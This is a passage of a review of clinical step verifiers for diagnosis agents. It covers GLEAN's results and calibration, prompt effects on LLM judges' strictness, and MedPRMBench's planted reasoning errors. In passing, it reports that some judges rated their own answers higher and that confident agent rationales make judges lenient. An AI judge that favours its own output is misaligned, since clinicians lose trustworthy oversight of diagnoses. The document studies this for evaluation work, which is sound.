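| Self-consistency | 0.913 / 0.161 | 0.849 / 0.153 | 0.823 / 0.210 |
| Outcome reward model | 0.823 / 0.238 | 0.833 / 0.215 | 0.715 / 0.267 |
| Med-PRM | 0.810 / 0.468 | 0.752 / 0.363 | 0.611 / 0.552 |
| GLEAN, one guideline | 0.915 / 0.126 | 0.889 / 0.131 | 0.837 / 0.170 |
| GLEAN, three guidelines | 0.979 / 0.063 | 0.956 / 0.079 | 0.890 / 0.135 |
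| GLEAN, three guidelines and extra checks | 0.986 / 0.045 | 0.958 / 0.075 | 0.906 / 0.119 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives slightly different figures in places, such as an AUROC of 0.9789 instead of 0.9794 for diverticulitis with three guidelines.

With three guidelines, GLEAN had the best AUROC and Brier score on every disease and for both models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the version with extra checks reached AUROCs of 0.976, 0.906 and 0.933, while the best competing methods reached 0.901, 0.819 and 0.846. Zhang and colleagues report that, overall, GLEAN improved AUROC by 12% and reduced the Brier score by 50% compared with the best baseline.

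GLEAN's advantage was much less consistent when it used only one guideline. Another method had a higher AUROC in three of the six combinations of model and disease. In both pancreatitis tests, that method was P(True), given the trajectory and the same guideline. So asking one question about the whole case sometimes worked better than asking about each step and adding up the answers.

The Brier scores somewhat overstate GLEAN's advantage over the baselines. GLEAN used 100 labelled trajectories to correct its probabilities, but Zhang and colleagues do not describe a similar correction for the baselines, apart from training the outcome reward model. Rescaling the self-consistency or P(True) scores with the same labels could have improved their Brier scores considerably, though it would have changed how they rank trajectories little, if at all. AUROC is therefore the fairer comparison, and GLEAN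 with three guidelines also has the best AUROC.

Calibration was also weaker within each disease than overall. With three guidelines and Qwen2.5-7B, the calibration error was 0.042 for all trajectories together but 0.072 to 0.099 for the separate diseases. Smaller samples explain part of this difference. Pooling the data probably also lets overconfidence for one disease cancel out underconfidence for another.

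All four measures are statistical. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) distinguishes such measures from clinical utility, which also accounts for the consequences of each kind of error. Estimating GLEAN's clinical utility would require weighing the harm from wrong diagnoses it passes against the time physicians spend on correct ones it flags.

### What each part contributes

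To see how much each component of GLEAN contributes, Zhang and colleagues started with P(True) and added the components one at a time. They used Qwen2.5-7B with one guideline, on all diseases together.

| Version | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.650 | 0.372 | 0.380 |
| + trajectory | 0.694 | 0.366 | 0.372 |
| + guideline | 0.794 | 0.261 | 0.270 |
| + accumulation over steps | 0.855 | 0.223 | 0.237 |
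| + calibration | 0.857 | 0.036 | 0.155 |

Adding the guideline raised AUROC the most. Calibration hardly affected the ranking but cut the calibration error to about a sixth. In a separate test of the full system, AUROC was 0.63 with an empty guideline, 0.76 with a short abstract and 0.86 with the detailed text. The score with an empty guideline is slightly below that of plain P(True), so judging each step did not help when the judge had only its own medical knowledge.

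The guidelines also matter more than exactly how GLEAN combines the scores. For Qwen3-30B with three guidelines, the minimum alone gave an AUROC of 0.939, the average alone 0.903, and both together 0.939, so the lowest score at each step contained nearly all the useful information. Adding the maximum and the spread did not consistently improve the results.

With the discount β at 0.1, the last step of a typical trajectory has about 90% of the total weight. The AUROC was still 0.899 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.936 for Qwen3-30B, compared with 0.914 and 0.939 at the chosen value of 0.5. Most of GLEAN's ability to predict the outcome therefore seems to come from the judge's answer on the last step, where the agent names the disease. The judge sees the earlier steps in its prompt when it scores that step, so it can take them into account, but their own scores add little. Zhang and colleagues do not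 report a version that uses the last score alone.

The extra checks brought smaller gains. For Qwen2.5-7B, guideline expansion alone raised the AUROC from 0.914 to 0.932, differential checks alone raised it to 0.930, and both together raised it to 0.947. Expansion does not use the patient's recorded disease, so the questionable way competing diagnoses were chosen cannot explain the whole improvement.

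A different shortcut could affect all versions that use a guideline. Every correct trajectory for a diverticulitis patient ends in diverticulitis, so the judge compares it with documents on diverticulitis. The wrong trajectories end in other diagnoses, so the judge usually compares them with other documents. If the judge answered YES more often with the diverticulitis documents than with a page on gastroenteritis, for example, the scores would separate correct trajectories from wrong ones even if the judge ignored the patient. Only three diagnoses could be correct in this test, while an emergency department sees many more causes of abdominal pain.

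A control, such as a verifier given only the name of the diagnosis, could show how much this matters, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026), which covers agents that turn clinical questions into database queries, shows why such controls are useful. A baseline given only the question reached an AUROC of 0.955 at recognising unanswerable questions, and the researchers concluded that part of their system's near-perfect result came from the structure of the benchmark.

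### Choosing the best of 16 trajectories, and the cost

A verifier can also improve an agent's answers. In a Best-of-16 test, the agent works through each case 16 times and the verifier picks the highest-scoring trajectory. The table shows the share of cases where the chosen diagnosis was right.

| Selection | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| None (one trajectory) | 52.2% | 58.9% |
| P(True) | 53.8% | 61.3% |
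| Self-consistency | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| P(True) with trajectory and guideline | 72.4% | 69.0% |
| GLEAN, one guideline | 73.6% | 71.7% |
| GLEAN, three guidelines | 76.6% | 78.3% |

This large improvement required no retraining of the agent. With one guideline, more trajectories did not improve Qwen3-30B's accuracy, which was 72.0% with 4 trajectories and 71.7% with 16. With three guidelines, accuracy rose from 73.8% with 4 trajectories to 78.3% with 16.

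Best-of-16 suits stored records, where another attempt takes only computing time. With a real patient, 16 trajectories might request 16 different combinations of tests, which somebody would have to perform. A hospital could more easily use it after the test results are in, as a second opinion on the diagnosis.

Checking a single trajectory is fairly cheap. The figures below are averages per case for Qwen2.5-7B.

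| Method | Model calls | Tokens | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 78.3 | 135,200 | 0.837 |
| GLEAN, one guideline | 4.7 | 22,100 | 0.857 |
| GLEAN, three guidelines | 14.0 | 78,000 | 0.914 |
| GLEAN, three guidelines and extra checks | 20.3 | 132,700 | 0.935 |

With one guideline, GLEAN used about a sixth as many tokens as self-consistency and ranked the trajectories slightly better. With extra checks, it used almost as many. But most of GLEAN's tokens are input to the judge, and input tokens are much cheaper than output tokens.

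The extra checks involve three more guidelines, so they should add about 14 calls to an average trajectory when they run. The average increase was 6.3, which suggests that around 45% of the trajectories were uncertain enough to trigger them. The AUROC of 0.935 is below the 0.947 reported for both checks in the earlier comparison, probably because that comparison applied them to every trajectory.

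### Using GLEAN on another agent

Hospitals replace and update their software, so a verifier may have to assess an agent it was not calibrated for. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having each Qwen model judge the other's trajectories, using three guidelines.

| Judge | Agent | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.914 | 0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B | 0.906 | 0.031 |
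| Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B | 0.939 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3-30B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.920 | 0.117 |

Ranking remained good when each model judged the other's trajectories. Qwen3-30B ranked the smaller model's trajectories slightly better than that model did itself, but its calibration error was more than twice as high on them as on its own. The smaller judge didn't have this problem, and two models are too few to say how often it occurs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the calibration can be partly specific to one agent.

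The confidence system in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* has a stronger form of this limitation. It learns from each agent's own trajectories, so a new agent requires new data collection. GLEAN has an advantage here because it needs only 100 labelled trajectories, so a hospital could recalibrate it after every major update.

GLEAN would probably need new calibration for a much better agent. The two Qwen models are right in only 52% and 59% of cases, and the test set was designed so that half its diagnoses were wrong. If the 100 calibration trajectories had the same even split, a probability of 50% means that the judge's scores provide no evidence either way. For an agent such as MIRA, which is right in about seven of eight cases, the same scores should give a probability of about 88%. Without new calibration, GLEAN's probabilities would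 be too low, and it would send many good diagnoses for extra checks.

### Evidence about the steps themselves

These tests rely on a single label for each trajectory, which is whether the final diagnosis matches the record. GLEAN therefore learns to associate the scores from a lucky guess with success, and the scores from careful work with failure when an unusual case leads to the wrong diagnosis.

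The high AUROC figures therefore do not measure how many faulty steps the judge accepts or how many acceptable ones it rejects. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) similarly criticizes AUROC and calibration error for comparing confidence with the outcome without testing whether the confidence reflects the reasoning. In its experiments, the stated confidence of models that process both images and text changed only slightly when the researchers substituted a different trajectory. GLEAN's scores may well respond more strongly, because they come from a judge that reads every step. A test with deliberately altered steps would show whether they do.

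The clinician study comes closest to such evidence. Three clinicians reviewed 50 trajectories of three to eight steps, with a mix of right and wrong diagnoses. In each, they marked the step where the agent made its first diagnostic error, if any. They agreed substantially on errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. On five-point scales, they gave GLEAN's confidence scores an average of 4.36 for ease of interpretation and 4.12 for clinical usefulness, and gave the tool 4.67 for overall usefulness. One comment was that the scores were "useful to know where to review".

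These ratings are encouraging, but three clinicians are a very small sample, and no comparison group reviewed the same trajectories without GLEAN. The clinicians also saw GLEAN's confidence and uncertainty beside each step while looking for errors. A sudden drop in confidence could have drawn all three to the same step, which would raise their agreement. Zhang and colleagues also report that 87% of the interpretability ratings and 90% of the usefulness ratings fell within one point, but that is not a very demanding standard when most ratings are near the top of a five-point scale.

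Zhang and colleagues could have tested the step scores much more directly, because they had both the first error clinicians marked in each trajectory and GLEAN's scores for the same steps. They do not report whether the low scores fell on the errors, so GLEAN's rates of misses and false alarms on individual steps remain unknown.

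## How prompt wording makes a judge stricter or more lenient

Zhang and colleagues did not compare GLEAN's strict wording with a neutral prompt, so we do not know how much the strict wording reduces misses and adds false alarms. The best available evidence comes from other tasks, where researchers changed a judge's instructions but not the material it judged.

### Strict and lenient instructions compared

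Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested judges that read an agent's trajectory and a written safety policy, then decide whether the agent behaved safely. They wrote a strict and a lenient version of the policy that covered the same risks. For example, the strict version used "must not" where the lenient one used "should avoid". Switching from the strict version to the lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, depending on the judge, almost always from unsafe to safe.

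The effect would probably be smaller on ordinary cases. Human annotators gave different labels under strict and lenient standards in about 10% of the benchmark's trajectories, but Weng and colleagues raised this share to half in their sample. If the cases in the switching test had the same mix, a judge that matched the human labels perfectly would have changed about half of its verdicts.

The researchers also rewrote the policy, and three annotators confirmed that its meaning had not changed. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of those that changed when the same prompt was rerun. For three of the four judges, moving the exceptions into a separate section at the start changed the most verdicts. With a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, the rewrites changed no more verdicts than rerunning the same prompt did. Clinical guidelines also contain many exceptions, such as for pregnancy or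 poor kidney function, so their layout could affect a small judge's verdicts too.

*SLMJury* (2026) gave small models different personas for judging whether a solution was correct. The lenient persona, which told the judge to "give partial credit", lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 10.2 percentage points because the model accepted wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. The strict persona lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 11.9 points when the model could write up to 8,192 tokens, because it reconsidered correct verdicts and rejected sound solutions. The strict persona had almost no effect on the same model when its output was limited to ten tokens.

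The best judges in that study, including Qwen3-14B, kept nearly the same accuracy under all six personas. GLEAN's judges are also Qwen models and answer with a single token, so the instruction to be "strict and conservative" may have less effect than expected. But stable accuracy is weak evidence for this, because a judge can make fewer misses and more false alarms while its accuracy stays the same.

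### Sixty judge designs with similar accuracy

The same kind of trade-off appears in a larger experiment. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort into 60 judge designs. Each judge received 600 difficult exam-style questions, each with an AI model's answer and the verified correct answer, and decided whether the AI's answer was correct. The judges' accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%.

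Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false positives, meaning wrong answers that the judge accepts as correct. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the base prompt to 52.4% with the longest prompt. The last two columns below are calculated from the published error counts and leniency rates. Each row covers 12,000 verdicts.

| Prompt | Errors | Leniency | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
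|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 406 | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
| Short, with examples | 386 | 73.3% | 283 | 103 |
| Long, with more examples | 475 | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |

Compared with the base prompt, the longest prompt prevented 81 wrong acceptances but added 150 wrong rejections. Accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 96.0%, so accuracy alone would not have shown that the judge had become stricter.

The leniency rate can also mislead, because it falls whenever wrong rejections increase, even if the judge catches no more wrong answers. With the longest prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro's leniency fell from 82.6% to 28.9% even though its wrong acceptances rose from 19 to 22, because its wrong rejections rose from 4 to 54. The longest prompt worked much better for gpt-oss 120b, an open model from OpenAI, reducing wrong acceptances from 16 to 4, though wrong rejections rose from 9 to 25.

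It is hard to tell which part of the longest prompt made the judges stricter. That prompt added 14 worked examples, a five-step procedure and a list of principles, including that a single critical error makes the whole response false. The procedure also required the judge to check the reasoning even when the final answer matched the correct one. In some of the rejections counted as wrong, the judge may therefore have followed its instructions and found a flaw in the reasoning behind a correct answer. GLEAN's list of six faults works similarly, because each added fault is another reason for the judge to answer NO.

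More detailed prompts can also help. When judges rated how toxic a sentence was, longer prompts brought their ratings closer to those of human annotators.

The choice of model affected leniency more than the prompt did. Average leniency ranged from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was judging answers from another Google model. Reasoning effort made no significant difference.

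The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high. Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the majority verdict as the truth if at least 90% of the designs agreed on an answer, so they would have missed an error that nearly all judges shared. The task was also easier than checking a clinical step, because the judges were given the correct answer.

### Examples that teach a judge to say yes

Many prompts include a few solved examples to show the judge what to do. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts in these examples affects the judge. Llama-3.1-8B, the judge, compared 200 answers from each of two video question-answering datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, with reference answers. The researchers changed only the four examples in its prompt. Two human annotators labelled the same answers, and another language model settled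 their disagreements. The table shows how many answers the judge accepted.

| Examples with the verdict "yes" | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4 (two sets of examples) | 55.5%, 55.0% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Examples skewed towards "yes" raised acceptance 20 to 30 points above the human consensus, while an equal skew towards "no" left it almost unchanged. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards accepting, so a skew towards "yes" adds to that lean, while a skew towards "no" must first overcome it.

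The "no" examples may have lowered the probability of "yes" without making "no" the more likely answer. This explanation is untested because the researchers did not record the probabilities of "yes" and "no". A system such as GLEAN, which uses the probabilities themselves, would detect such a drop.

The result comes from one small judge and one set skewed in each direction. The set with three "yes" verdicts also had a different mix of question types, although the researchers give good reasons to think this was not the cause.

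A judge can accept about as many answers as humans do and still get many individual verdicts wrong. With the examples in its prompt skewed towards "no", the judge accepted 33 NExT-QA answers that the human consensus rejected and rejected 30 that the consensus accepted. These errors nearly cancelled out in the acceptance rate, although almost a third of the verdicts were wrong. Developers who add examples to a step verifier's prompt should balance the "yes" and "no" verdicts in them, and still compare the verifier's verdicts on individual steps with those of physicians.

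Neither this study nor the comparison of 60 designs checked clinical steps, so their percentages do not apply to GLEAN. Their results still make it likely that a prompt can change the kind of errors a step verifier makes, even if its overall accuracy looks the same.

### How often judges pass bad clinical answers

*CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models on 40 rare cases, each in five versions, most of which left out some clinical information. A panel of two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the answers on seven aspects, including diagnosis, differential reasoning and use of evidence. The researchers then collected 142 answers that the panel had failed, meaning they scored 0.25 or lower out of 1 on at least one aspect.

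Four judges received the full case and the correct diagnosis and scored these answers with the same rubric. A score of 0.75 or higher counted as a pass.

| Judge | Failed answers with a valid score | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (a medical model) | 138 | 138 (100%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 142 | 126 (88.7%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 80 (56.7%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 68 (47.9%) |

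The correct diagnosis helped GPT-4o-mini catch wrong diagnoses, of which it passed 15.5%, but it still passed 97.0% of the failures in differential reasoning. This is a concern for step checking, where the judge must assess the reasoning and usually has no correct diagnosis to compare it with.

All four judges are small or older models, so current models may do much better. Two of them, HuatuoGPT and GPT-4o-mini, had also written the answers under review, and both tended to give their own answers higher scores than the other judges did. The test included only failed answers, so a judge that failed everything would have had a perfect result, and the test did not measure how many good answers the judges would reject.

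*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, gave 27 judges the same prompt and 1,019 trajectories, both good and bad, of agents that operate computers and phones. Human annotators had determined whether the agent completed its task in each one. Across all judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one.

Two judges given identical instructions had similar accuracy but tended to make opposite errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 84.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 83.3%. Claude rejected 19.1% of the successful trajectories and accepted 12.8% of the failed ones, while Gemini rejected 4.5% of the successful ones and accepted 26.0% of the failed ones. A prompt that makes one model suitably strict could therefore leave another too lenient.

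Sun and colleagues trace much of the leniency to the agent's account of its work. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions from the prompt changed 22.7% of verdicts, compared with 5% to 7% for changes to the screenshots. GLEAN's judge also reads the agent's rationale, and a confident rationale may make it more lenient in the same way. Strict wording is a reasonable attempt to counteract this.

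Few medical researchers check their judges for such tendencies. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, found 49 healthcare studies that used language models as judges, and 36 of them reported no bias testing.

### What strictness costs over a whole trajectory

A low false-alarm rate per step can still produce many false alarms, because a trajectory has several steps. If a verifier wrongly rejects a sound step with probability f, and errors on different steps are independent, the chance that it flags at least one step in a faultless trajectory of T steps is:

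P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)^T

For f = 5% and five steps, this gives 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

| False-alarm rate per step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 34% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 57% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 83% |

In practice, false alarms probably cluster. If GLEAN retrieves an unsuitable guideline, for example, the judge may reject several sound steps in the same trajectory. The false alarms would then affect fewer patients than the table shows, but each affected trajectory would contain more of them.

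Physicians also need to know what share of the flags are right. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 steps are faulty and the verifier catches 80 of them. A false-alarm rate of 5% on the 900 sound steps adds 45 false flags, so 80 of the 125 flags (64%) are right.

| False-alarm rate | Faulty steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
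| 20% | 80 | 180 | 31% |

The ClinTraj audit, discussed below, found that a step judge was far stricter than physicians, so high false-alarm rates are a realistic concern.

A stricter prompt should normally help the verifier catch more faults as well. Suppose it raised the share of faults caught from 80% to 95% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. Among 100 faulty steps and 900 sound ones, the verifier would flag 15 more faulty steps and 135 more sound ones, so physicians would review nine extra false alarms for every extra fault found. This could be worthwhile for a step that might perforate a patient's colon, but hardly for a blood test done slightly early. GLEAN's prompt applies the same strictness to both.

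As agents make fewer errors, a larger share of a verifier's flags are false alarms. If only one step in 50 is faulty, a verifier that catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound steps will flag 16 faulty steps and 49 sound ones per 1,000, so about 25% of its flags are correct. A prompt that suits a weak agent may therefore be too strict for a better one.

### When calibration cancels out strictness

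GLEAN does not use its step scores as flags, so these problems do not affect it directly. Its calibrator, which turns the summed logits into a probability, can correct for a judge that is uniformly too strict.

Suppose strict wording lowers every step's logit by the same amount, c. With GLEAN's discount of 0.5, the total over T steps falls by:

c · (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … + 0.5^(T−1)) = 2c · (1 − 0.5^T)

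The drop is 1.75c for three steps and 1.99c for eight. Because it is nearly the same for short and long trajectories, the calibrator can largely offset it with a higher constant b.

In the four-step example from the previous section, the total was 2.58 and b was −0.5, which gave a probability of 89%. If c = 1, the total falls by 1.875 to about 0.71. With b still at −0.5, the probability would be 55%, but raising b by 1.875 brings it back to 89%. A hospital that changes the prompt therefore has to recalibrate GLEAN, even if the agent and the judge stay the same.

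No single constant can exactly correct the drop for every number of steps. The drops for three and eight steps differ by 0.24c, which changes a probability near 50% by about six percentage points if c = 1 and the two weights add up to 1. Without the discount, the total would fall by 3c for three steps and 8c for eight, and no single constant could correct both even approximately.

The correction is less exact with several guidelines. The logit of the lowest score falls by c, but the logit of the average may fall by a different amount. For guideline scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, a c of 1 lowers the logit of the average by only 0.62. This probably matters little in GLEAN, because the lowest scores contain nearly all the useful information.

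A fixed cut-off doesn't adjust for the shift, so the shift can change which steps are rejected. Suppose a verifier rejects every step that scores below 0.5. The table applies a shift of c = 1 to the four step scores from the same example.

| Step | Original score | Score after the shift | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Still accepted |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.14 | Still rejected |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.46 | Accepted before, now rejected |
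| 4 | 0.90 | 0.77 | Still accepted |

Lowering the cut-off to 0.27 would restore the original verdicts, but developers need steps that physicians have labelled to find the right cut-off. GLEAN's 100 calibration trajectories have labels only for the final diagnosis.

Calibration also cannot fix the scores when prompt wording changes how steps rank. For example, a neutral prompt might give 0.85 to an ultrasound that is a reasonable second choice and 0.60 to a premature diagnosis. A strict prompt that requires the best next step might lower the ultrasound to 0.47 but the diagnosis only to 0.50. The diagnosis would then score higher than the ultrasound, and adding a constant to both logits cannot reverse their order.

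In practice, a change in wording probably shifts the judge's strictness uniformly to some extent and also affects some cases differently from others. In the safety experiment, switching from strict to lenient moved almost all the changed verdicts in one direction, as a uniform shift would. In the comparison of 60 designs, the longest prompt turned 2.5% of all verdicts from acceptance to rejection and 0.6% from rejection to acceptance. A uniform shift towards strictness cannot turn rejections into acceptances, although random variation between runs may explain part of that 0.6%.

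Zhang and colleagues could test whether GLEAN's strict wording helps or harms its predictions of the final diagnosis by running a neutral prompt on the same trajectories and comparing the two prompts' AUROC, which depends only on ranking. This test would need no new labels, but testing whether the strict wording also ranks individual steps better would require physicians' verdicts on those steps.

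## MedPRMBench: which planted errors step verifiers find and miss

To count the faulty steps a verifier misses, researchers need reasoning in which those steps are already marked. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba built a large collection of such reasoning, called *MedPRMBench*. They had language models plant errors in correct reasoning about medical questions, asked physicians to review the result, and then tested which errors a range of verifiers noticed. The benchmark came out in April 2026, and the figures below are from a later revision.

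MedPRMBench uses reasoning chains rather than agent trajectories. Both have steps, but in a reasoning chain the question gives all the patient's data at the start, and the steps contain only written reasoning.

### Process reward models and Med-PRM

GLEAN gives a general language model a prompt that explains how to judge a step. A process reward model instead learns to judge steps from labeled examples. Developers show it many reasoning chains in which every step is marked "+" for correct or "−" for faulty, and adjust the model until its verdicts match the labels. It is called a "reward" model because its scores can also serve as rewards for training a second model to reason better.

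At the end of each step, the model assigns a raw value z to each label. These values give the probability that the step is correct:

P(+) = e^(z₊) / (e^(z₊) + e^(z₋))

GLEAN's score is the same kind of ratio, with YES and NO in place of the two signs. During training, the penalty for each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right label. If a step is faulty and the model gives "+" a probability of 0.9, the right label, "−", has a probability of 0.1 and the penalty is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30. If the model gives "+" a probability of 0.2, the penalty falls to −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22.

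The hard part is getting the labels. Experts can write them, but this is expensive. A cheaper method has a model continue from a given step many times and scores the step by how often it reaches the right answer. Suppose an agent sensibly orders an ultrasound, but only 3 of 16 continuations end in the right diagnosis. The ultrasound then scores only 0.19. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) objected to this method in *Med-PRM* because it undervalues sound early steps that happen to precede a wrong answer.

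To train their own model, Med-PRM, Yun and colleagues had a language model check each step against passages retrieved from clinical guidelines and medical literature. This is close to what GLEAN's judge does, except that they used the verdicts as training labels. Those labels therefore came from a language model rather than from physicians.

Med-PRM improved the underlying models' performance by up to 13.5% on five medical question sets and two open-ended diagnosis tasks. When Yun and colleagues combined it with Meerkat, an 8-billion-parameter medical model, accuracy on the MedQA exam questions passed 80%, which they describe as a first for a model of that size.

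Med-PRM was much less useful for agents. When Zhang and colleagues included it in GLEAN's tests, it reached AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.81, depending on the disease and the agent. This is probably because exam questions present complete cases, so a model trained only on them has not learned to judge whether an agent should order a CT scan at a given moment.

A later paper, *FaithMed* (2026), supervises the reasoning with rubrics instead of the single verdict. The rubrics cover asking a clear clinical question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the result. A language model drafted and refined them, and a medical expert made the final edits.

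Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from GLEAN's, criticise Med-PRM in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* for giving scores without reasons and retrieving documents only once. Their verifier, Med-TIV, explains its verdict and can search for more evidence while it reads. They trained it on Med-PRM's data but left out the step labels and used only one label for each whole chain. A small model's accuracy on MedQA rose by 23.5% in relative terms when Med-TIV chose among its answers. Such gains show that a verifier helps pick right answers, but not which faulty steps it would miss.

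### Planting errors in correct reasoning

Zheng and colleagues drew their questions from seven existing medical datasets. They kept only questions that a small model, GPT-4o-mini, got wrong in at least four of eight attempts. Experts had already written out the reasoning for 3,711 of the 6,500 test questions. Language models wrote it for the other 2,789, and the researchers kept only reasoning that ended in the right answer.

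A language model created each corrupted chain from the correct version, an error type, a suggested place for the error and two worked examples. It also listed the steps it had made faulty. Because such lists can be wrong, a program compared the two versions and corrected the list. Many corrupted chains contain two or three error types. On average, a corrupted chain has 9.6 steps, 3.3 of them faulty.

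Next, 86 physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed the chains. One physician judged the original reasoning and the error labels, then a checker, almost always a different physician, reviewed that work. The checkers changed 17.1% of the records. The reviewers also found mistakes in 12.2% of the supposedly correct chains (17.7% of those written by experts and only 5.3% of those written by models).

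The test set has 6,500 correct and 6,500 corrupted chains, with 113,910 step labels in total. Another 6,870 questions, with both kinds of chain, are for training.

### An invented test result and a correct diagnosis

In one test example, the correct diagnosis is immature teratoma, a tumour that most often grows in the ovary. At step 5, the corrupted chain cites a result for AFP (alpha-fetoprotein), a protein that some tumours release into the blood, but the case contains no AFP result. The chain uses the invented value again in steps 8 and 9 and still reaches the correct diagnosis.

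Outcome checking would give this chain full marks. A step verifier can catch the error at step 5 by checking the case for the AFP result, which isn't there. By step 8, the error is harder to catch because the value has already appeared in the text and can look like an established fact. GLEAN's judge has some protection against this because its prompt separates the observations from the agent's rationale, but it still has to check where the value came from.

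The invented value did not make the answer wrong here, but doctors also use AFP to monitor some tumours during treatment. A physician who trusted the invented value could later misread a real result.

### Seven kinds of clinical error

This table lists the seven of the benchmark's 14 error types that are closest to what can go wrong in a diagnosis agent's reasoning. The examples follow Zheng and colleagues' definitions.

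| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| False medical fact | The reasoning relies on outdated diagnostic criteria |
| Contradiction | The patient has no fever, but a later step blames dehydration on a persistent high fever |
| Invented finding | A step calls creatinine (a measure of kidney function) normal, although nobody has tested it |
| Ignored patient context | A child gets an adult dose |
| Deleted prerequisite | A step recommends a CT scan with contrast dye without considering kidney function |
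| Removed safety check | A patient with sudden chest pain gets no check for a torn aorta |
| Narrowed differential | The reasoning considers only a heart problem as the cause of chest pain |

The other seven are unnecessary tests, circular arguments, confident claims that contradict the case, mistakes about timing, distracting information, rejection of valid alternatives and wrong numbers.

The categories overlap. Failing to consider a torn aorta could count as a removed safety check or a narrowed differential, and one faulty step can have several labels. This makes the results for any single category less clear-cut.

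### How the score works

The main measure, PRMScore, gives equal weight to recognising faulty steps and recognising correct ones:

PRMScore = ½ · F1(faulty) + ½ · F1(correct)

F1 measures how well a verifier identifies one class of steps:

F1 = 2 · hits / (2 · hits + all wrong verdicts)

In F1(faulty), the hits are the faulty steps the verifier rejects, and in F1(correct), they are the correct steps it accepts. The wrong verdicts include both misses and false alarms, so their number is the same in both formulas.

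The hypothetical verifier from the first section rejected 12 of 20 faulty steps and accepted 70 of 80 acceptable ones, so 18 of its verdicts were wrong. Its F1 is 24 / 42 ≈ 0.57 for faulty steps and 140 / 158 ≈ 0.89 for acceptable ones, which gives a PRMScore of 73%.

A verifier that accepts every step is useless, but it still scores 38.5% on the corrupted chains, which the main results cover. The published results imply that about 37% of the steps in these chains are faulty, so tossing a coin for each step would score about 49%.

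### Results for 20 prompted judges and a trained model

Most open models did badly compared with a coin flip. Five open medical models averaged 54.8%, and six open reasoning models averaged 53.8%. Nine larger models, which the researchers accessed online, averaged 70.4%. The best of the 20 prompted judges was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with 75.4%. Stronger models have come out since, so prompting can probably do better today.

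Zheng and colleagues also trained their own process reward model, starting from the open model Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B scored 57.5% as a prompted judge, and the trained model scored 86.6% after one pass through the training chains. The table compares the trained model with some of the other verifiers on the corrupted chains.

| Verifier | PRMScore | Faulty steps found | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
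| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7% | 82.5% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.8% | 64.0% | 72.3% |
| Meditron3-8B | 46.8% | 9.7% | 96.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 39.0% | 85.7% | 15.9% |
| Med-PRM | 56.1% | 83.8% | 39.9% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 86.6% | 75.7% | 95.2% |

QwQ-32B found more faulty steps than any other verifier in the table, but only because it rejected nearly everything. Meditron3-8B accepted nearly everything, so it missed many faulty steps. Med-PRM, like QwQ-32B, rejected most of the correct steps. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Med-PRM because it normally uses retrieved documents, and the description of this test does not mention any.

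The trained model scored higher than GPT-5.4 because it raised far fewer false alarms, although it found slightly fewer faulty steps. GPT-5.4 rejected about a quarter of the correct steps. If it did the same on faultless five-step trajectories, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 77% of them.

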